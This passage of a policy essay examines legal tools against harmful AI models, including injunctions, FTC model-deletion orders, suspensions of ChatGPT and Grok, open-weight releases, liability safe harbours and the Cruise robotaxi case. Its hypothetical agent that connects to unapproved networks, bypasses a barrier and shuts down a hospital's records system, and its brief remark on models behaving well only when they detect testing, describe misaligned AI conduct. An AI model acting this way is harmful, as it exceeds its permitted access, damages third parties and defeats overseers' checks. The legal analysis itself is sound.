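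A mistaken pause would be expensive but not disastrous. If the computers cost $2 million a day, a ten-day false alarm would waste $20 million. The developer could then resume training from a saved copy of the partly trained model. It is therefore reasonable to allow a short pause on fairly weak evidence, but an order that lasts for months needs much better evidence. The FRONTIER Act's expiry dates would be a good example for AB 1 to follow.

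The Office coordinates responses to wildfires and earthquakes, so it knows how to act quickly, but it has much less experience with AI. The evaluators whom AB 1 would place inside large developers could help, because someone who works there every day is more likely to know which system to switch off.

### When will an American court issue an injunction?

Without a special statute, a court decides whether to issue an injunction under general rules. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), the Supreme Court set out what a claimant must show:

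1. it has suffered an irreparable injury;
2. money cannot adequately compensate for that injury;
3. the balance of hardships between the two sides justifies an order;
4. an order would not harm the public interest.

A claimant can win a case and still not get an injunction. A jury found that eBay had infringed MercExchange's patent on a method of selling goods online, and the appeal court thought an injunction should follow almost automatically. The Supreme Court disagreed, and the trial judge then refused one, partly because MercExchange had been willing to license its patents for money.

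The hospital whose records the AI system shut down has a better argument for an order than MercExchange had, because money cannot bring back a patient who died during the failure. An order that only kept the system out of the hospital's network would put little burden on the companies. But the hospital would also have to show a real prospect of another intrusion, which would be hard if the bank had already stopped using the system.

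An order shutting the model down for everyone would be much harder to get. Other hospitals might depend on the model, which would count against the order under the public interest test. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), a case about orders against the federal government, the Supreme Court also held that an injunction should be no broader than necessary to give the claimants complete relief.

Trials take years, so claimants often ask for a preliminary injunction first. Under *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a claimant must show that it is likely to win the case and likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order. The Supreme Court rejected a lower standard that required only a possibility of irreparable harm.

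This makes it hard to use injunctions against rare catastrophes. Few judges would call an accident likely if it had a 1 per cent chance of happening, even if it would cost $100 billion. Injunctions suit a fault that has already hurt someone and will probably do so again. The injunction sought against OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in concerns a fault of that kind. To stop an improbable disaster, a legislature needs to require courts or officials to consider the size of the harm as well as its probability.

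### Telling a developer what to do

An American federal court cannot simply order a developer to make its model safe. Rule 65(d) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires an injunction to state its terms specifically and describe in reasonable detail what the defendant must do or stop doing. A federal appeal court applied similar reasoning in 2018 to an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. The FTC had ordered LabMD, a medical laboratory, to set up a reasonable data security programme. The court threw out the order because it did not specify what LabMD had to do, and a judge could not have decided whether LabMD had obeyed.

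Suppose an agent connects to networks its customer never told it to enter, the fault that caused the hospital's trouble. A bad order and a workable one might read as follows.

| Part | Bad order | Workable order |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | the model | version 4, wherever the developer runs it as an agent with network access |
| Requirement | make it safe | block every connection to an address that the customer has not approved |
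| Measurable test | none | no unapproved connection in 3,000 tasks, which the verifier chooses and keeps secret |
| Deadline | promptly | network access off within 24 hours; repair ready for testing within 30 days |
| Verifier | the developer | a laboratory that the regulator chooses and the developer pays, with ten days to report |
| End date | none | access returns once the repair passes; the order expires after 180 days unless the regulator makes a new finding |

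If the regulator serves the workable order on 1 March, the agent loses network access by 2 March, but customers can still use the model to write or translate. The repair is due on 31 March and the laboratory's report on 10 April. The order ends by 28 August unless the regulator renews it.

As with the password test, a clean result would not rule out rare failures. After 3,000 clean tasks, the agent could still be making as many as about 1,000 unapproved connections per million tasks. A regulator worried about hospitals might therefore require 30,000 clean tasks, which would lower that limit to about 100 per million.

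The order requires the developer to put a barrier around the model, rather than to make the model behave better. A model might behave well only because it detects that it is being tested, but a barrier that it cannot alter blocks the connection however the model behaves. The developer can choose how to build the barrier, so the order will not become outdated when someone invents a better method.

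### Destroying a model

The FTC has made several companies delete models built with data they should not have had. It does this to stop companies from profiting from the data after deleting the original files.

Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that the company misled users about facial recognition, which was on by default for most of them, and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Under a 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete those photos, any facial data it had extracted without consent, and every model it had developed even partly with users' photos or videos. It had 90 days to delete the models and confirm the deletion to the FTC in a sworn statement.

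In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, settled a case over Kurbo, its weight-loss app for children as young as eight. The government alleged that the app collected children's data without proper parental consent. WW agreed to delete the data, destroy any models built with it and pay $1.5 million. The 2023 Rite Aid order concerned a pharmacy chain whose cameras wrongly identified customers as shoplifters, leading staff to follow, search or accuse innocent people. Besides the five-year ban, the order required Rite Aid to delete the images it had collected and any models it had built with them, and to tell outside companies holding the material to do the same.

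These orders relied heavily on what the companies reported about themselves. Someone who signs a false sworn statement risks prosecution, but an outsider can hardly prove that no copy of a model survives. An assessor checked Rite Aid's data security programme, and the company's chief executive had to certify compliance every year.

The orders also had limited immediate effect on the two companies. Everalbum had already closed the Ever app and renamed itself Paravision, and it said its latest facial recognition model did not use Ever users' data. Rite Aid said it had stopped using facial recognition more than three years earlier. The orders prevented both companies from going back to the old models, and showed other businesses that they could lose software built with wrongly collected data.

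Deletion would cost a frontier developer far more. If it had spent $500 million training a model and one document in a thousand came from an unlawful source, an order worded like Everalbum's would require it to delete the whole model, even though the unlawful data probably contributed very little. Everalbum, WW and Rite Aid all settled, so no court had to decide whether the FTC could impose deletion on a company that contested the order, as a frontier developer almost certainly would.

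Deleting a model is usually a poor remedy for dangerous behaviour. The developer can often restrict the model instead, and might train the same fault into a replacement. Deletion can also destroy evidence that victims need to prove a defect. If a court orders deletion, an independent custodian should keep a sealed copy until the lawsuits are over.

### ChatGPT's four weeks away from Italy

Italy's data protection authority took the opposite approach, imposing a quick suspension that ended once OpenAI had made specific changes. On 30 March 2023 it ordered the company to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models, told people too little about the collection and did not check users' ages. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy.

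In April the authority set out its conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI had to publish a clearer privacy notice and let both users and non-users of ChatGPT object to the use of their data. It also had to ask users to confirm their age and, by the end of September, introduce a system to verify it. Most of the other deadlines fell on 30 April. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, after telling the authority what it had changed.

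The authority obtained many changes in four weeks, some of which also benefited users elsewhere in Europe. Most were to notices, forms and settings, which a company can change quickly and an official can check by visiting a website. The authority had less success with the model itself, where an order can achieve only what engineers know how to do. It wanted people to be able to correct false statements that ChatGPT made about them, but OpenAI said this was technically impossible and offered to delete the information instead.

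### Grok's sexualised images

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. According to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, this resulted in at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images.

Indonesia and Malaysia acted fastest: Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026 and Malaysia on 11 January. Ofcom (2026), Britain's communications regulator, announced an investigation of X on 12 January. By 15 January, X said it had introduced measures to stop people using the Grok account to create intimate images of others. Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February, after X gave assurances about safeguards.

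X therefore changed its product within days, before any regulator had made a final finding against it. So many governments and newspapers were pressing the company that it is hard to attribute the change to any one of them. The fix also seems to have been incomplete. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) covered an investigation that still found explicit material on Grok's platform in June.

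According to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*, Ofcom planned to test the service in February and March with its own accounts and devices rather than rely on the company's word. Such testing is a good way to check a restriction on a feature, because the regulator sees what an ordinary user would see and does not need access to the model.

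Ofcom has been much slower to reach a decision. Digital Policy Alert's timeline shows that Ofcom narrowed the case on 14 October to X's duties on illegal content and on complaints and reporting. In *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties*, Ofcom said that the narrower focus should help the case progress, and that it would issue a provisional notice if it had reasonable grounds to think X had broken the law. Nine months after opening the case, it had not yet issued one. In the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, nevertheless called X a good early example of a company that had changed its behaviour, though he was speaking about X in general rather than Grok.

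British law also leaves some chatbots uncovered. Katten's *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms* explains that the Online Safety Act treats AI images shared on a social network like any other post, but does not cover a chatbot that talks only to its own user, does not search several websites and cannot generate pornography. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* reports that Ofcom warned the law limits its power to act on standalone chatbots that produce sexual deepfakes. Ofcom could therefore pursue X over images on the network and still be unable to act against the same model in a separate app.

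One victim, the Labour MP Jess Asato, asked the High Court in July to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*). If she wins, the court could order that Grok never produce a sexualised image of her. That order would be clear, but xAI could obey it by blocking only her name and face, leaving everyone else unprotected.

The European Commission was also investigating under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, but had not decided the case by 3 December. Vergnolle points out that X had filed three annual risk reports without assessing Grok, and that one of them rated the spread of child abuse images as a low risk. She wonders whether Europe needed its new ban on "nudification" tools or should have enforced existing law. Her criticism of the delay is fair, but the ban is useful because it applies to the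 AI system itself, so the Commission does not first have to establish whether a chatbot is part of a social network.

### Copies that no order can reach

xAI could change Grok for everyone because Grok ran on its own servers. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, could not do that with Kimi K3.1 Pro. It published the model's weights on 4 November 2026, and a month later the model led the open-weight field, about three months behind the best closed models, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

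Suppose researchers now discover that Kimi can help criminals attack water systems, and a court orders Moonshot to withdraw it. Moonshot can delete the files from its pages and stop selling access. Separate orders might make other websites remove their copies and cloud companies stop running the model. These steps make the model harder to find, but someone who downloaded it in November can keep using it on a private computer, and nobody has a list of such people. Meta faced the same problem on a smaller scale in 2023, when the weights of its LLaMA model leaked. It sent takedown requests, but people had already shared the files through networks with no central server to shut down.

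An injunction from an American federal court binds the defendant, its staff and anyone who knows of the order and actively works with them. It does not bind a stranger who has already downloaded the model. The court could still order Moonshot to warn users about the fault or to keep the same ability out of its next model.

Moonshot made one safety change while it still controlled every copy of the model. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The previous version had scored 33 per cent. A regulator that considered 81 per cent too dangerous would have had to act before 4 November.

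A developer that has no office, staff or money in a country can also ignore that country's orders, even if its model runs on its own servers. In January 2025, the Italian authority asked DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, what personal data it collected and where it stored them. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Two days after asking, the authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but people who had already installed it could reportedly still use it.

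App stores, cloud companies and payment firms usually have offices where the harm occurs, so authorities can often put pressure on a foreign developer through them. In serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to make payment firms and advertisers stop working with a service, or to make internet providers block it. A developer may also comply because it wants customers in the country. Italy's competition authority closed a separate case against DeepSeek in January 2026 after the company promised clearer warnings that its chatbot can make things up.

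The AI Act requires foreign developers to appoint a representative in the Union so that the Commission has somebody to contact. Developers of open-weight models are exempt unless the model has systemic risk. But a representative cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

### Acting before the developer has been heard

Developers normally get a hearing before they receive an order, though they object that a quick order can destroy a business before anyone has tested the evidence. Ofcom must give a company a full opportunity to respond to its provisional findings before it makes a final decision. Where developers need more procedural rights than the EU's AI Act provides, a recital of the Act, reproduced by Springlex, gives them the rights in the EU's product surveillance law. These normally include at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts, except in urgent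 cases.

The Grok investigations show how slow careful procedure can be, since X's users waited most of the year for a ruling. American law has long allowed officials to act first in an emergency if the owner can challenge them afterwards. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court let the city seize poultry it believed to be rotten without a prior hearing, because people might have eaten the meat before a hearing took place. California similarly suspended Cruise's driverless cars in 2023.

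The precedent supports suspending a hosted model for a few days much more strongly than deleting one. A developer that wins its challenge may have lost customers during a suspension, but it can switch the model back on, which it can't do after a deletion. The more permanent an order is, the stronger the case for hearing the developer first. Publishing open weights is also permanent, so a regulator that fears a release would be dangerous has good reason to order a short delay even before the hearing.

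Orders also hurt people who did nothing wrong. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared programmers in Italy with programmers in other European countries after ChatGPT became unavailable in Italy. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while use of tools to bypass the block increased. The quick recovery suggests that the harm was brief, but also that the order became less effective as people evaded it. Businesses depend on AI much more now than in 2023, so a sudden suspension would probably do more damage.

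Suppose a fault causes $5 million of expected harm a day. Suspending the whole model would prevent all of it but cost users $20 million a day. Switching off only network access would prevent $4.5 million and cost users $1 million. The narrower order would leave society $3.5 million a day better off, while the suspension would leave it $15 million a day worse off. But if the fault had a 1 per cent chance each day of causing a $100 billion accident, the expected harm would be $1 billion a day. Even if the narrower order prevented 90 per cent of that, $100 million a day would remain, so suspending the model would be worth the extra $19 million a day.

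For a hosted model, a regulator can often reduce the disruption to users by ordering the developer to restore the previous version. Customers keep the service, though with a less capable model, and most developers already keep old versions running for a while. This does not help if the old version has the same fault, so the regulator should have it tested before the developer moves customers to it.

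## Does obeying one rule protect a developer from another?

Suppose a regulator orders a developer to stop its agent from entering networks without permission. The developer builds a barrier, an outside laboratory tests it, and the regulator closes the case. Two months later the agent gets around the barrier and shuts down a hospital's records system. The developer did everything the order required, but that may not help it when the hospital sues. Legal systems differ in how much weight courts give to obeying a safety rule and to breaking one.

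| Weight in court | If the company obeyed the rule | If the company broke the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive | the claim fails (fully approved medical devices in the US) | the company was careless (many American states) |
| Presumption | the victim must show that the rule was inadequate (Texas, for federal product standards) | the company must prove otherwise (negligence in California; product defects in the EU) |
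| Some evidence | the jury weighs it (most American claims) | the jury weighs it (New York, for agency rules) |
| None | strict liability for activities such as blasting | rules unrelated to the accident |

In most American negligence claims, a company that obeyed the rules can tell the jury so, but the jury may still decide that a careful company would have done more. Courts allow this because safety rules are usually minimums and are often out of date. How much compliance proves also depends on the rule. Filing New York's disclosure statement is no evidence of safety. A developer that follows its safety framework under SB 53 has better evidence, but it wrote that framework itself. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) notes that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a document that describes its precautions only in general terms.

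Breaking a rule usually affects a developer's liability more than obeying one does. Many states treat breaking a safety statute as carelessness in itself, which lawyers call negligence per se. California only presumes carelessness, and the company can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a sensible person trying to obey the law would have done. Both approaches apply only if the statute was meant to prevent the kind of harm that happened and to protect the kind of person who suffered it.

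That condition could defeat the hospital's claim. If the developer's framework promised a test for unauthorised network access and the developer skipped it, the developer violated SB 53. But SB 53 is meant to prevent catastrophes, and a court could well decide that the legislature did not have the loss of a week of hospital records in mind. The hospital could still show the jury the broken promise as ordinary evidence.

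The rule also gives developers a reason to promise less. A developer that commits to forty specific tests has far more commitments it could break than one with a framework like xAI's, which contains hardly any. A regulator can remove much of this advantage by setting a minimum standard for frameworks, which California's law does not do.

### Article 10 of the European directive

Under Article 10 of the EU's Product Liability Directive, a court must presume that a product is defective if the claimant shows that it did not meet a mandatory safety requirement intended to protect against the damage the claimant suffered. The Directive's recitals give the example of a product that lacks legally required logging. This example matters for AI because, without the presumption, a company would benefit from failing to keep a log.

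The presumption will be easiest to use against AI in regulated products such as medical devices, once the AI Act's rules for them apply in 2028. Its use against general-purpose models is less certain, because lawyers could argue about whether Article 55, which requires developers to assess systemic risks, is a product safety requirement, and whether it exists to protect an individual patient from a faulty answer. The Code of Practice is voluntary, so breaking it would not by itself trigger the presumption.

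Compliance helps a company much less. A court considers safety requirements when it decides how much safety people could expect, but a product that meets all of them can still be defective. The company has a complete defence only if the defect came from doing what the law required. A developer that chose its own safeguards, as the AI Act allows, could rarely use this defence.

### Riegel and Wyeth

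Two American cases about medical products show how much can depend on a statute's wording.

Federal approval of a product can protect its manufacturer from injury claims under state law. In 1996 a doctor inflated a Medtronic balloon catheter in Charles Riegel's blocked artery, using more pressure than the label allowed. The balloon burst, and Riegel needed emergency bypass surgery. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the catheter after its most demanding kind of review, which took an average of 1,200 hours per device. Federal law bars states from imposing any safety "requirement" on a device that differs from the federal ones or adds to them. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a jury verdict imposes a requirement just as a state regulation does, because it amounts to a finding that the manufacturer's design was not good enough. Riegel's claims against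 Medtronic therefore failed.

The Court added that a jury sees the patient whom a device injured but not the patients whom it helped, so an agency can better weigh the harm against the benefit. This argument is strong when the agency has actually done so. The decision still allowed people to sue a manufacturer that broke the FDA's rules.

In 2000, a physician assistant treating Diana Levine for a migraine injected her with Phenergan, a nausea drug made by Wyeth. The drug entered an artery, and Levine developed gangrene and lost her forearm. The FDA had approved the drug's label, which warned of this danger but did not forbid the method of injection. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court still upheld her award of about $6.7 million against Wyeth.

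Congress had never written a clause for drugs like the one for devices, so Wyeth had to argue that it could not obey both the FDA and the Vermont jury. But an FDA rule allowed manufacturers to strengthen a warning before getting approval, so Wyeth could have obeyed both. Makers of generic drugs cannot do this because they have to copy the original label, so in *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011) the Court blocked claims against them for inadequate warnings.

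A law requiring approval for AI models could therefore have quite different effects on victims, depending on a few words.

| What the AI approval law provides | Likely effect on an ordinary damages claim | Closest case |
|---|---|---|
| Full safety review; states may not add "requirements" | blocked, unless the developer broke the federal rules | *Riegel* |
| The same clause, but no real review of safety | mostly survives | *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) |
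| Full review, no clause; developer may add safeguards at once | survives | *Wyeth* |
| Full review, no clause; every change needs permission first | blocked if the claim depends on such a change | *PLIVA* |

The last row matters more for AI than for drugs, because developers change their models so often. A regulator might want to approve every update because updates can introduce faults, but that rule could also give the developer a defence that Congress never discussed. A careful drafter would therefore let developers add safeguards immediately and report them later.

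A legislature that chose the first row would give developers certainty but leave many victims without compensation, however badly the regulator had misjudged the model. It could set up a fund to compensate them. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, cites estimates that victims receive about half the money that American tort cases award, compared with 85 per cent under the federal programme for vaccine injuries.

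### Certification in exchange for protection

Ball proposes a version of this bargain without a government licence for each model. He starts from the "regulatory markets" that Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued for in 2023. The government would license several private regulators, and each company would have to choose one. The regulators would compete on cost and new methods of supervision, including some that use AI.

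Ball proposes a voluntary scheme. A developer could ask a licensed private body, now usually called an independent verification organisation, to certify that the developer meets the body's safety standards. The body would audit the developer every year. In return, the developer would get a safe harbour, meaning that nobody could sue it in tort for harm that other people caused by misusing its models.

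A developer would lose this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The protection also would not cover a model that escaped during the developer's own testing, or claims under consumer protection or civil rights statutes. If a criminal used a certified model to attack the hospital, the hospital could not normally sue the developer. If the bank's agent entered the hospital's network on its own, the hospital could sue because nobody had misused the agent, though the developer would probably argue that the bank had misused it by giving it so much access.

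Ball mainly argues that AI will be a foundation for other activity, like electricity or the telephone. Fraud victims cannot sue the phone company just because the fraudster used a phone. He adds that because human intelligence has so many uses, almost any harm from an artificial version would be foreseeable, and a developer would end up liable for whatever its customers did. He also worries that lawyers will pursue the richest company in the chain, whether or not it was the most at fault.

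The comparison with telephones is weaker than it seems, because a phone line carries a fraudster's words, while a model can write them and its developer can train it to refuse. Ball's argument about uncertainty is stronger. With certification, a developer would know which standard to meet, which would reduce the distortions that Kolstad and colleagues described.

A safe harbour reduces what a certified developer gains from doing better than the standard. Suppose an extra safeguard costs $50 million and would prevent $200 million of expected harm from misuse. A developer that had to pay for all that harm would buy the safeguard. A developer with a complete safe harbour might not, because it would save nothing in damages. Ball mentions a milder alternative, in which a court would presume that a certified developer took reasonable care unless victims proved otherwise. If victims succeeded one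 time in five, the safeguard would save the developer $40 million, which is less than it costs. If they succeeded one time in three, it would save about $67 million and be worth buying. Ball also mentions a variant that would limit full protection to incidents below a certain size, such as $500 million of property damage. That seems wise, because the standard is least likely to have anticipated the largest accidents.

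Legislators have taken up parts of the idea. An early version of California's SB 813, from 2025, would have made certification a defence to claims for injury and property damage. Virginia considered a licensing system for verification organisations in 2026, but Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the law it passed, SB 384, only orders a study.

### Will certifiers compete to be lenient?

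Writing about Illinois, Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects that auditors paid by developers will compete to cause their customers the least trouble. He thinks the uncertain threat of a lawsuit will eventually be a developer's only reason not to hire an auditor who approves it without real scrutiny. A safe harbour would remove much of that threat.

Ball's answer is to penalise every developer that uses a lenient certifier. Suppose two developers choose the most lenient certifier, and a badly supervised model from one of them does great harm. The government could revoke the certifier's licence, and both developers would lose their protection. Each therefore has a reason to avoid a certifier with careless clients.

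This would work better in an industry with hundreds of companies. If one certifier supervised three of the five leading developers, revoking its licence would expose all three to lawsuits on the same day. A government might hesitate to do that, and the developers would know it. The threat of revocation would be more credible if the government could impose smaller penalties first, such as fining the certifier or suspending its right to take new clients.

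The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft, would require large developers to hire a licensed verification organisation but give them no safe harbour for doing so. It would instead protect the verifiers. Nobody could sue a verifier when a catastrophic risk of a model it had audited came true, unless the verifier's wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. The claimant would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence. A summary from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte describes verifiers as immune from claims of loss from any model they have audited, but the draft limits the immunity to catastrophic risks.

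Without this immunity, few people would start a verification business, since one missed fault could ruin them, and a verifier with $20 million in assets could not pay for a $10 billion disaster anyway. But the immunity applies even if the verifier was grossly careless, and a company that suffered only property damage could not sue it at all. The draft relies on licensing instead. The regulator would have to revoke a verifier's licence if the models it passed turned out not to be safe enough, or if technology had made its methods obsolete. That may keep verifiers honest if the regulator has the staff and the will to enforce it.

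### When the risk assessment becomes evidence

Verification produces many records, which can later be used against the developer in court. Suppose an engineer writes in March that an agent left its permitted network in 3 of 200 tests. The developer releases the agent in April, and in June it enters a hospital's network. The hospital's lawyers can demand the engineer's note before trial, and it would help them prove that the developer could have foreseen the accident. If a manager had replied that a repair would delay the launch, the hospital might also seek punitive damages.

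Meeting the federal fuel-tank standard did not protect Ford from liability for the Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could rupture when another vehicle hit it from behind. The standard at the time did not cover rear-end collisions, but Ford's own crash tests had revealed the weakness, and there were cheap ways to reduce it. In 1981 a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages, relying heavily on what Ford had learned from the tests.

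Records can also help the developer. If the engineer's note led to a repair and 2,000 clean tests, the developer could use its records to show the jury that it took the problem seriously, instead of asking the jury to take its word for it.

Cybersecurity gives some evidence of how companies act when they fear that a record of their problems could be used against them. When hackers break into a company, its lawyers often hire the investigators, hoping that legal privilege will keep the findings out of court. In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed lawyers, insurers and investigators. They found that lawyers often told investigators not to write down recommendations and limited who inside the company could see the conclusions. As a result, the people who needed to repair the system might never read what was wrong with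 it.

This supports Ramakrishnan's worry about the threat of lawsuits and is a reason to require record-keeping as well as testing. The draft Great American AI Act would require developers and verifiers to keep complete audit reports and supporting material for five years. It would exempt reports sent to the government from freedom of information requests, so a journalist or a rival could not get them that way. But it contains no general ban on using the reports in court, so the hospital could still demand them from the developer.

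A law that requires records cannot stop engineers from writing vague or guarded ones. American law on air accidents offers a compromise. Lawyers in a damages claim can use the facts that National Transportation Safety Board investigators collected, but not the Board's conclusions about why the plane crashed. A similar rule for AI could protect the frank analysis that a developer sends to a regulator after an incident, while leaving logs and earlier test results available to victims. Extending the protection to tests before release would go too far, since those are often the only proof of what the developer knew.

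### What the Great American AI Act would displace

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Trahan had already faced significant pushback over the Act's pre-emption clause, which would displace some state laws for three years. In July the two sponsors introduced a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the larger draft, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026).

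The clause would stop states from making or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, whatever the model's size. Development includes training, fine-tuning and a developer's decision before deployment about whether a model is safe enough. The clause would not affect state laws of general application or laws about what happens once a model is deployed.

| State law or proposal | Likely effect of the draft |
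|---|---|
| SB 53, RAISE Act and Illinois law | largely displaced |
| Texas's ban on developing AI to make child sexual abuse material | displaced |
| Child safety rules for chatbots | disputed |
| AB 1: power to suspend training | displaced |
| AB 1: power to suspend public use | survives |
| SB 27: cap on computing power for research | probably displaced |
| SB 27: waiting period before internal research use | unclear |
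| Negligence, contract and general consumer law | survive |

The chatbot rules show how hard it is to separate development from use. DLA Piper's *US Federal* predicts that laws on companion chatbots will remain unaffected. Bullock is less sure, because a company may be able to obey some of them only by training its model differently. He points to *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). California had banned the sale of meat from pigs that could not walk, but federal law prevented states from regulating how slaughterhouses worked. The Supreme Court struck down the ban as it applied to slaughterhouses because it effectively regulated how they worked. A state that banned the sale of models trained in a certain way would probably lose for the same reason.

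Whether the draft pre-empts SB 27's waiting period may depend on what counts as deployment. For most purposes, the draft defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, but the definition in the pre-emption clause doesn't mention a third party. California could argue that a developer deploys a model when it lets its own researchers use it, so a limit on this use applies after deployment and is not pre-empted. The developer would answer that using a model to build the next one is development. The sponsors could settle this by adding a sentence on whether internal use counts as deployment.

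The draft would also have overridden state laws on development before its own duties took effect. If it had become law on 1 January 2027, those state laws would have lost their force that day. The government would have had until the end of June 2027 to set up a system for reporting incidents. Large developers would have had until January 2028 to publish a federal safety framework and hire a verifier, leaving the country without compulsory frameworks for up to a year. The frameworks would then have been compulsory for two years, because all these provisions, including the pre-emption clause, would have expired in January 2030. Delaying pre-emption until the federal duties began would avoid the gap.

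In some ways the federal duties would be better than the state ones they replaced. Developers would have to report the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control even if nobody had been hurt, which SB 53 does not require. State attorneys general could receive the reports and sue to enforce the federal rules. But IAPP's *A view from DC* notes that the draft gives no federal agency a veto over a model's release. States would lose their power over development, and models would not get the federal review that medical devices receive.

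American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that supporters want one national baseline to replace a growing patchwork of state laws. This is a reasonable aim, and the draft is much narrower than the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. But DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that groups representing industry, civil society and labour also opposed it, and Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) described the White House as sceptical of strict requirements on companies.

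Bullock calls the draft the best federal framework anyone has proposed, but thinks it would do more harm than good as written. He would accept replacing the three state laws on catastrophic risk with their federal equivalents. He mainly objects that the clause would also block any laws states might pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, when the risks may be greater. This objection is persuasive because states have passed AI laws much more easily than Congress has. A clause limited to the duties the federal law imposes would give developers most of the uniformity they want.

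The hospital could still sue under the draft, because the pre-emption clause says that it does not alter "any remedy existing under the common law". This distinguishes the draft from the device statute in *Riegel*. The hospital could even argue that the developer had trained or tested its model carelessly. It could no longer rely on a breach of SB 53, but it could rely on a breach of the federal rules. A developer that had passed its audit could offer the result as evidence of care, but the jury could still find that it had been careless.

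New liability statutes would be less secure. If a state legislature made developers strictly liable for harm caused by the way they trained their models, or required them to buy insurance before training, a developer could argue that the statute specifically regulates development and is not an existing common-law remedy. Much of what Weil wants from state legislatures might therefore have to wait three years.

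## How did the instruments work after a Cruise robotaxi injured a pedestrian?

No real accident has yet tested the proposals for frontier models, but all four kinds of legal control have already been applied to a different AI system, which drove the robotaxis of Cruise, a company controlled by General Motors (GM).

At about 9.30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman on a pedestrian crossing and drove away. The impact threw her into the next lane, where a driverless Cruise car braked hard but ran her over before it stopped. The car then tried to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7 miles an hour. Cruise later explained that the car had misclassified the frontal collision as a side impact.

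### The permits that put the car on the road

Cruise needed permission from two state agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decided whether the cars were safe to drive on public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decided whether they could carry passengers. In August 2023, CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023) allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides anywhere in San Francisco at any hour, with no limit on the number of cars. Until then, it could charge only in part of the city, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m.

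The city had asked for a slower expansion, citing 92 unplanned stops by driverless cars, mostly Cruise's, reported in 911 calls during the last seven months of 2022. It also calculated that Cruise's cars had injury collisions much more often than human drivers. The CPUC replied that about 790,000 miles of driving was too little to support that comparison. This was a fair statistical objection, but it also meant that the good safety record the CPUC saw in Cruise's own reports proved little.

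The CPUC approved the expansion because Cruise had submitted a complete and reasonable passenger safety plan. The CPUC set no standard for how well the cars had to drive and left their technical safety to the DMV. Its resolution acknowledged, however, that near misses might be early signs of serious accidents. The DMV halved Cruise's driverless fleet that August after a collision with a fire engine, according to NACS's *Cruise Self-Driving Cars Suspended in San Francisco* (2023).

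A refusal in August might not have prevented the accident. Cruise already had permission to carry passengers without a driver anywhere in the city at any time, as long as it didn't charge them, so the same car could have been at the same junction. Ordinary test drives would also rarely reveal the fault, because it appeared only after the car had hit someone.

### What Cruise told the regulators

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, requires companies to report certain crashes of automated cars within a day and to update the report on the tenth day. NHTSA's *Consent Order* explains that the written account must cover what happened before, during and after the crash. California also had its own reporting rules.

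By the morning of 3 October, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged the woman, according to an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) published. The firm worked for Cruise and GM and interviewed no regulators, but it had access to Cruise's internal messages. It found that Cruise's staff planned to play regulators a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself", so they did not mention the dragging aloud. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably stopped officials from seeing the whole video clearly.

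| Authority | What Cruise told it on 3 October | When it received the full video |
|---|---|---|
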